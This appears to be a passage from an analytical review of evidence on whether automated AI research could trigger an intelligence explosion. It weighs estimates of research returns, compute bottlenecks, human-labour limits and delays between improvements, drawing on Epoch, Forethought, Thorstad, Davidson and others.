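The numbers behind the 18-fold fall imply an r of about 5, so the fall is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. Transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so each 10 per cent gain took 2 per cent more work than the last. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though he may have overestimated both.

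The same body of work gives values of r from about 0.3 to about 5, a range that includes the threshold for an explosion. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A transistor count is a single specification that engineers deliberately try to raise, whereas economy-wide productivity is an average over farms, hospitals and shops, where better chips are only one source of improvement. AI software probably lies between these two cases, but we can't work out where from either one.

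Even the estimate for the whole economy is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of Jones's equation with random fluctuations to the same data, using 66 pairs of successive years. Their best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5, which gives an r of 0.245. They also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. λ was negative in six of these, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. In the other 94, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056.

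That seemingly narrow range assumes that research effort affects productivity at all, which the data barely support. Both series rose steadily for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations would be. A statistical test could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers has driven American productivity must believe it for other reasons.

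There are other good reasons to link research to technological progress, since new technologies do come from research. But the result is a warning that we can learn little about how two quantities are connected from the fact that both rise smoothly. The same warning applies to AI, where researchers, computing power and efficiency have all been rising together for over a decade. The result also gives more weight to a 2021 critique by Guzey and colleagues, who argued that the findings of Bloom's team change when one measures research input in other reasonable ways, especially for Moore's law.

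Even for a simple product, it can be difficult to choose which research to count as the input. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light but gave up, because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it and they could not construct a data series that covered all the relevant research.

Measuring the output can be just as hard. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese productivity growth over a similar period after 1978. One is 3.6 per cent a year and the other is close to zero, mainly because they use different figures for China's real output. Dividing each estimate by the same growth in research would give very different values of r.

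### Estimates for software

Software is closer to the case that matters for an intelligence explosion, and its efficiency is easier to define. For the open-source chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues inferred efficiency from Elo ratings. They knew how many points the engine gains from faster hardware, so they could convert an improvement in the program into the extra computing power that would have raised the rating by the same amount. A gain of about 99 Elo points counted as a doubling of efficiency.

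The survey comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Forethought reports Epoch's central estimates for chess and four other fields, and says that the image-recognition analysis measured research input by the number of researchers in the field. The table lists these estimates with the two cases from Bloom's team and shows, for each value of r, the extra work that every further 10 per cent gain requires.

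| Field | r | Extra work for each further 10% gain |
|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1948–2014 | 0.25 to 0.32 | 35% to 46% |
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 13% |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | 9% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 | 6% |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 3.5 | 3% |
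| Semiconductors, 1971–2014 | about 5 | 2% |

Four of the five software fields have values above 1. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of them to the leading AI systems, and mentions a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch that suggested a value at least as high for large language models.

The central values of r are very uncertain. For image recognition, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4. In Alexander's chain, an r of 2.4 ends the series after about 169 days, and the central value of 1.4 ends it after about 340. With an r of 0.8 the series never ends, and the hundredth breakthrough arrives after ten years. If we trust the method, the estimate makes an explosion look more likely than not, but the range is far too wide to establish that one would happen.

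The method is also open to doubt because it is often unclear whose work to count, as Erdil and colleagues point out. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow group usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose efficiency and the narrow group both double every year, while the broad group grows by 26 per cent a year. Then r is 1 if one counts the narrow group and 3 if one counts the broad group.

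Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they used, which grew quickly over the same years. If some of the progress came from running more and larger experiments, these estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower for AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

Another mismatch is that the image-recognition estimate covers the computing power needed to train a system, while the simple feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run one. In image recognition, the two kinds of efficiency have improved at similar rates, doubling every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running, according to OpenAI figures that Forethought cites. But the rates may differ in the future.

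Forethought's least reliable estimate of r is the one for algorithms in general. A survey of many classes of algorithm found that the median class improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems. Over roughly the same decades, the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of around 4. However, close to half of the classes had barely improved, while another quarter had doubled their efficiency every one to three years. The median is at the edge of the group that barely improved, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have moved r most of the way to zero.

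After weighing these estimates, Forethought adjusts r upward to account for methods that multiply the benefits of better training, such as fine-tuning a finished model or making it produce text faster. It also adjusts for improvements in what AI systems can do, which efficiency measures partly miss. Each adjustment might raise r by up to a factor of two. With both adjustments, Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, falling to between 0.5 and 2 once hardware stops growing.

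The adjustments are based on judgement and are as large as the quantity they adjust. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of the final range on a logarithmic scale, so the range leaves open which side of the threshold AI research is on. I think this is the right reading of the evidence from software, even though most of the measured values are above 1.

### Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency

The simplest estimate of r for modern AI divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues made this estimate in September 2026, counting three inputs to research: human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with the research. They calculated the growth of total effort as the average growth of the three inputs, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each.

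For efficiency they took a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that it triples every year. They assumed that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also triple every year, in which case the weights do not matter, and they treated the third input as too small to change the result. That gives

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1,

which is exactly the threshold. The neat answer comes from rounding, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough.

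Other estimates of efficiency growth would give quite different results. Ho's team looked only at pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. For all stages of development, Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 estimated a gain of 3.5 times a year, and Ho in 2026 estimated 10 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that pretraining gains depend on model size, ranging from 1.5 times a year for small models to 2.5 times for the largest. Research effort is also uncertain, since estimates of staff growth at the leading laboratories range from doubling to tripling each year. The table shows r for each combination.

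| Estimate of efficiency growth | Yearly gain | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 times | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 3.5 times | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| Ho, all stages | 10 times | 3.32 | 2.10 |

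The two estimates for all stages of development are meant to measure the same thing, but one gives an r nearly twice as high as the other. A single estimate can also be too uncertain to show whether r is above 1. Forethought quotes Epoch's estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency would then grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, which implies an r between 0.5 and 1.5 if research effort triples every year.

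The high figures should be treated with some caution. An informal analysis that Forethought cites found that the cost of running a language model of a given ability had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, a tenfold fall each year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Estimates vary even more across individual tasks. OpenAI estimated that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the analyses of games were rougher and covered shorter periods.

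Low figures may be more relevant than they seem, because if the largest gains come only with larger models, some would disappear once computing power stopped growing. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would then have to rely on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful interpretation, in which researchers found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them, and would have found other methods if computing power had stayed fixed.

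The computing power used to run AI coding systems, which they treated as negligible, may not stay so. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running these systems had grown 100-fold in six months. As an invented example, suppose such systems account for a tenth of research spending and grow tenfold in a year, while the other inputs triple. Research effort then grows 3.4-fold, and r falls from 1 to 0.9 unless efficiency also starts to grow faster.

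An r of 1 is also less favourable to an explosion in this calculation than in Jones's equation with AI labour. Doubling efficiency doubles all research effort in Jones's equation, but effort here includes experiments and human researchers, so better AI raises only part of it. The return to research would have to be above 1 to make up for this.

### Human evolution and the fishing pond

All of these estimates come from humans improving technology. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about intelligence itself. Natural selection turned ape-like brains into human ones over a few million years, through the same blind process throughout, with no sign that each further step required exponentially more selection pressure. Yudkowsky argued that if improvements to a mind became steeply harder to find, human evolution should have slowed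 down, and it does not appear to have done so. In terms of Jones's equation, L stayed roughly constant while A kept rising, which points to a low β.

Thorstad expects the opposite. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch in shallow water and the remaining ones are deeper and shrewder. His examples include medicine, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, research spending in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

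Thorstad's evidence has the advantage of including measured research effort. For evolution, nobody can say how much "research" natural selection did in a given million years, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the minds of early hominids with ours. There is also a selection effect, because only a species whose intelligence had risen this far could ask the question. But evolution is more direct evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind, about which we can learn little from drugs and crop yields.

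Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. Turing's ability exceeded the average person's by a relatively small amount, but that was enough for him to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example is a single early point on the curve, from before anyone had found the easiest ideas. His objection applies equally well to evolution, which provides evidence only about the stretch up to human intelligence.

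Forethought gives reasons to think that the curve does not flatten just above human level. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that better methods could greatly reduce the computation needed. These arguments make a ceiling near human level less likely, but they do not show that r stays above 1 until AI approaches a much higher ceiling.

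Thorstad also objects that the Turing example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. This is a serious problem for the evolutionary argument too. Evolution improved brains, but those brains did not design the next generation of brains, so evolutionary history lacks the relevant feedback loop and is at most evidence about β.

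Thorstad grants that human research productivity has declined partly because each researcher has more to learn, which would be less of a problem for an AI. But he argues that the main difficulty lies in the problems themselves, because any sensible researcher, human or AI, makes the easy discoveries first. He is right, and as he notes, many models of an intelligence explosion already include this effect.

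He then argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the researchers' speed compounds as well. In the chain with 5 per cent extra work, the hundredth breakthrough is about 125 times as hard as the first, but by then the AI is over 12,000 times as fast, so it makes that breakthrough in a fraction of the time the first one took. The outcome depends on which of the two compounds faster, and the fishing analogy does not show that.

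The same issue arises in Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who assumed that computing capacity kept doubling under roughly constant research effort. Thorstad correctly objects that effort in semiconductors rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, was increasing. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, not for a one percent improvement. Between 1971 and 2014 chip capacity rose about three-million-fold, and so did the absolute gain per year. If capability is measured by chip capacity, as in Bostrom's example, recalcitrance fell by a factor of about 165,000. Correcting for the extra effort lowers the exponent p in Bostrom's model from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a singularity.

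Thorstad's stronger point is that chip capacity is not intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found in a 2022 survey that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

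For chess and Go, this depends on the logarithmic Elo scale. The results in the other three fields can't be explained that way. They are good evidence that making one AI system more intelligent takes disproportionate amounts of computing power, but weaker evidence against the loop in Jones's equation, which needs more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. That loop would be weaker if many copies of one AI system thought of the same ideas and duplicated more work than a varied group of humans would, as they may. λ would then be lower for AI labour than for the human labour on which all the estimates of r are based.

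Thorstad also argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that past rapid growth does not show that growth will stay rapid. A 1960 model fitted an accelerating curve to world population and predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. This is a good reason not to extend any accelerating curve very far. Estimates of r that range from below 1 to above it are well short of extraordinary evidence. But they make it hard to dismiss a shorter period of acceleration, which needs r to stay above 1 for only a few doublings.

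### Companies that improve their own tools

Some sceptics point out that self-improving systems already exist and have not exploded. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of Intel. The company uses computers to design its chips, and better chips make those computers more powerful, yet its growth has slowed as it has become larger. Naam says the same of Google, whose revenue, staff and servers were all still growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

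Jones's equation can accommodate this without ruling out an explosion in AI. Intel's engineering staff did not double each time its chips doubled in capacity, so better chips improved only some of the inputs used to make the next ones. With λ set to 1, the semiconductor figures imply a β of about 0.2. Better chips would then produce self-sustaining acceleration only if a 1 per cent improvement in them raised total research effort by more than about 0.2 per cent. Naam's example suggests that the feedback was weaker than that. It would be much stronger if AI systems did the research themselves.

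Vinding doubts that even this would be enough. He questions whether human software engineers are the main limit on progress, and argues that a million times as many agents writing better software would soon be limited by other things, such as hardware production and energy. If he is right, research could slow long before good ideas become scarce.

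## Limits set by experiments, computing power and human labour

Researchers can duplicate each other's work or run short of chips and other resources, and automation would make both problems much worse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so research labour would grow about a thousandfold. Experts disagree widely about how much this would speed up AI progress.

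### Duplicated work

If λ, the exponent on research labour in Jones's equation, is 0.5, then 100 times as many researchers make progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. A thousand times as many make it 32 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 1,000 times as fast. If λ is 0.25, even a million times as many researchers make it only 32 times as fast. Some of the loss comes from duplicated work, and some from work that has to happen in order, because nobody can plan the second experiment until the first has produced a result.

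We don't know what λ is for AI researchers. The American productivity data in the previous section could not even rule out a λ of zero, and the studies of AI research discussed below don't measure λ.

In Jones's equation, duplication makes each extra researcher less useful, but adding researchers always speeds up progress. With λ at 0.5, a trillion trillion times as many researchers would make progress a trillion times as fast, and a doubling of efficiency that now takes nine months would take 24 microseconds. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make unlimited progress in five minutes. They mention an alternative equation by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase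 in research can add. The parameters of Trammell's equation are harder to estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also objects that Jones's equation treats the number of researchers and their quality as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

### When labour cannot replace experiments

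A laboratory with a thousand times the researchers and the same chips cannot run a thousand times as many experiments. How much this slows its progress depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used by a cost-minimising firm when their relative price changes by one per cent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, so the scarce one limits output.

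The usual formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

research effort = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

E is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, and both start at 1. Suppose AI systems raise L to 1,000 while E stays at 1. With easy substitution, say σ = 2, ρ is ½ and research effort rises to

(½ + ½ × 31.6)² ≈ 266.

With poor substitution, say σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to

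1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.001) ≈ 2.

The same thousandfold increase in labour therefore multiplies research effort by 266 in one case and by 2 in the other, before any loss from duplicated work. The table also shows some values in between.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
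| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise. Once effort stopped growing, progress would slow, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

Davidson (2025) explains in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* how sceptics at Epoch AI have used this formula. A study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve only about five times as fast as today. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

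### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

None of those estimates comes from AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first one that does in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to changes in prices. If wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs would use four times as much computing power per researcher when σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5. They therefore plotted computing power per employee against the ratio of wages to computing prices, on logarithmic scales, and took the slope as σ.

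The study took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The study had no direct data on computing power for research. The news site *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, so the study applied that ratio to every company in every year.

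Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model. The first uses labour and raw computing power as inputs and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that either input can easily substitute for the other. The second replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments whose size keeps pace with the largest training runs. It gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

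The two versions give different results because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would with a good substitute for labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

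The answer largely determines whether software alone could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for the period after AI systems can replace human researchers, with computing power fixed. In the notation of Jones's equation, they are:

- if σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, so r must be above 1, as before;
- if σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share in research must be above 1;
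- if σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let even a fixed team of humans produce an explosion.

The raw-computing version uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, and it changed the estimate completely. The near-frontier version is affected most by the assumed ratio of research to training, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong".

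Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not bias σ if it were the same every year, but there is little reason to expect the error to be constant.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different samples and measures. With data from 2020 onwards, the two estimates are 1.49 and −0.77, and with DeepMind alone they are 2.30 and −0.01. A different way of calculating computing prices lowers the raw-computing estimate to 0.89, which takes it below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar.

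They urge caution about both results because the sample is small, the data are unreliable and it is unclear which version is right. Most of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training runs over time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and I would not average the two estimates, because they rest on incompatible assumptions about what an experiment requires.

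### The case for experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from statistical analysis of existing data, as their own estimates of r illustrate. Using published papers as the measure of research effort, they found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

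That calculation leaves out experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on researchers. If σ equals 1, adding AI systems increases only the labour third of research effort, so r falls to a third of its value, or between 0.4 and 0.63. Progress would then slow down, whereas the calculation without experiments implies a tenfold acceleration from the same data.

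As with chess engines, it is unclear whose work to count. Counting only papers about language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research, so r may be higher than measured. And Jones designed his equation for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research by orders of magnitude.

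Ho and Whitfill therefore propose assigning researchers computing budgets at random to measure how much less they discover with fewer chips. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much software progress comes from better data. If better data explain most of that progress, a software explosion is less likely.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and computing power, and using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

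Few organisations could afford to run such experiments at the largest scale, where testing whether an idea works takes as much computing power as a leading training run. A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying the obstacles to automating particular research tasks instead. Randomly assigned budgets would still address the weakness in Whitfill and Wu's data, where prices, staff and training runs all changed together.

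### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson expects computing power to be less of a limit than the manufacturing estimates suggest. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so they provide little evidence about a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one.

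His most important reply is that the supply of experiments can grow. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. If both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress again accelerates if and only if r is above 1.

Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter. Better algorithms don't raise the number of these, because frontier models use the same algorithms and become more demanding at the same rate. Davidson replies that this argument wrongly predicts a slowdown over the past decade. He believes that training runs grew much faster than the total supply of computing power in that time, which should have made near-frontier experiments scarcer. One reader answered that a single company could have kept running the same number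 of them by spending more on experiments as its models grew, and Davidson said he was not confident about the trend. The dispute therefore depends on the ratio of computing power for experiments to the size of training runs, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

Another reader argued that if computing power and research labour were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago, because computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and research labour by only three or four. Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple formula but weaker against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less.

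The same reader imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. That company would presumably progress far more slowly than OpenAI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the current human level. This is a good argument against a ceiling just above today's pace of progress, but not against one ten or thirty times higher.

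Davidson settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1, and argues that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown around 100,000-fold. It appears to matter earlier in the table above, where a thousand times the labour gives a speed-up of 10 at one end of his range and 32 at the other. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress could match a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year, despite the limit on chips.

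AI systems might also learn more per experiment by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight research tasks. In each task, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Every attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The study compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each task, using 24 experts in total.

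The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used its computing time on average 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach the same scores (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the formula above, this has the same effect as raising E, the scarce input. The efficiency advantage of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

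The tasks had quick feedback and clear measures of success, so the results may overstate how well models choose experiments in ordinary research. They are also weak evidence on whether small experiments can replace near-frontier ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but conclude that existing evidence does not settle how far such extrapolation can go.

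### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

Human labour can also be the scarce input. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) build on the economist William Baumol's observation that activities with little productivity growth absorb a rising share of an economy's spending. They argue that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". If research needs many tasks and AI systems can do only some of them, the remaining tasks eventually limit how fast research advances.

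Tadepalli applies their model to AI research. Suppose AI systems can do 90 per cent of research tasks, at unlimited speed. The human researchers can then all move to the remaining 10 per cent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour as before. If no task can make up for another, research becomes ten times as fast and no faster. In general, the ceiling is

(1 − automated share)^(−1/(1−σ)),

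where σ now measures how easily extra work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which Epoch AI uses in its own model of automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Growth cannot accelerate forever if humans always do a fixed share of tasks, but the ceiling can be very high, and it rises as automation spreads. Aghion and colleagues stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth, but Tadepalli shows that growth can keep accelerating even if humans always do some of the work. For that to happen, the ceiling and the efficiency of AI labour must each more than double every time cumulative research effort doubles. Fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

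To estimate the speed of automation, Tadepalli assumes that AI systems can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that this length follows the trend in METR's time horizon. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The ceiling then rises about 11-fold for each doubling of research effort, far more than the model requires. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, with an r of 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, automation was fast enough in 85 per cent of cases, but both conditions held in only 49 per cent.

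The estimate for automation assumes that research tasks are hard for AI systems because they are long, but some tasks may be hard to automate for other reasons. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Tadepalli's model also treats chips only as a way to run AI researchers and leaves out experiments, so it cannot rule out computing power as the limit.

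### Growth spurts

AI systems may also be good at improving only some parts of model training. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. In their example, training requires two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

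Suppose each process accounts for half the cost at first, so A₁ and A₂ are both 2 and A is 1. AI systems then keep doubling A₂, while A₁ stays the same.

| Doublings of A₂ | A₂ | Training cost (1/A) | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.750 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.625 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 16 | 0.563 | 1.78 | 11% |
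| 5 | 64 | 0.516 | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

After ten doublings, the second process is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, but training as a whole is only twice as efficient, because the first process still uses as much compute as before and now accounts for nearly all of the total. The feedback also weakens, because AI systems become better researchers only as overall efficiency rises.

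A spurt can still be large. If the process that AI systems can improve initially accounts for 90 per cent of the cost, overall efficiency can rise almost tenfold before it stalls. The first doubling of A₂ raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent, and someone watching only that measure could easily mistake the rise for the start of an explosion.

Progress can also stall because a process reaches its own limit. For example, if the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, their efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with those that take many, such as designing a new model architecture.

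The model holds A₁ fixed, which isolates the effect of AI. In practice, human researchers would keep improving the first process, so after the spurt overall efficiency would grow at roughly the pace of their improvements. Growth would speed up again if AI systems learned to improve that process too.

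## The shortest possible time between improvements

Even with plenty of ideas, chips and researchers, a laboratory needs time to turn a discovery into a better AI system. Smooth growth equations leave out this delay, so in them a gain speeds up research immediately. Ord makes the delay central in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

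The minimum time between improvements depends on what is being improved. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Improvements to pretraining take months to produce a better model, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Rewriting the scaffold, for example, doesn't change the model itself.

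Growth that happens in steps can sometimes be treated as smooth. If a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which engineers can safely ignore. A three-month step is much harder to ignore in a model whose doublings eventually take minutes.

### Alexander's chain with a one-day delay

Suppose, as in Alexander's chain, that the first breakthrough takes 9.125 days of work and each one makes the AI 10 per cent faster. This time, each breakthrough also needs one extra day to install, however fast the AI has become. The nth interval, in days, is

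T_n = 9.125 ÷ 1.1^(n−1) + 1.

The intervals between breakthroughs are 10.1 days, 9.3 days, 8.5 days and so on, and they shrink towards one day instead of zero. After 100 days, when the chain without the delay reached infinite speed, the AI has made only 18 breakthroughs and is 5.6 times as fast as at the start. After about five months it makes nearly one breakthrough a day. Since 7.3 breakthroughs double its speed, the speed then doubles about every 7.3 days, and there is no singularity.

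| Delay per breakthrough | 10 times as fast after | 1,000 times | A million times | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 days | 100 days | 100 days | shrinks to zero |
| 1 day | 116 days | 173 days | 245 days | 7.3 days |
| 1 week | 266 days | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 51 days |
| 90 days | 6.4 years | 18 years | 36 years | 1.8 years |

Even in the one-day case, the AI would be about 85 billion times as fast after a year as it was at the start, so some other limit would stop the speedup long before then.

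The 90-day case is slow mainly because the AI installs one breakthrough at a time and does nothing while it waits. A real laboratory would keep working during the delay and put everything it found into the next system. Suppose the AI does this with a one-day loop and has reached 100 times its original speed. It finds about 11 breakthroughs that day, so the next day's system is 285 times as fast as the original. That system finds 31 breakthroughs, which raises the speed to about 5,500 times the original. The system after that finds about 600, which raises it to more than 10^28 times. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but the speed is still finite on any given date, because only a finite number of days have passed and each adds a finite amount.

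### Two conditions for a singularity

Ord turns this observation into a theorem. Let T_n be the generation time of the nth round and ΔA_n the amount that round adds to capability. Capability reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if

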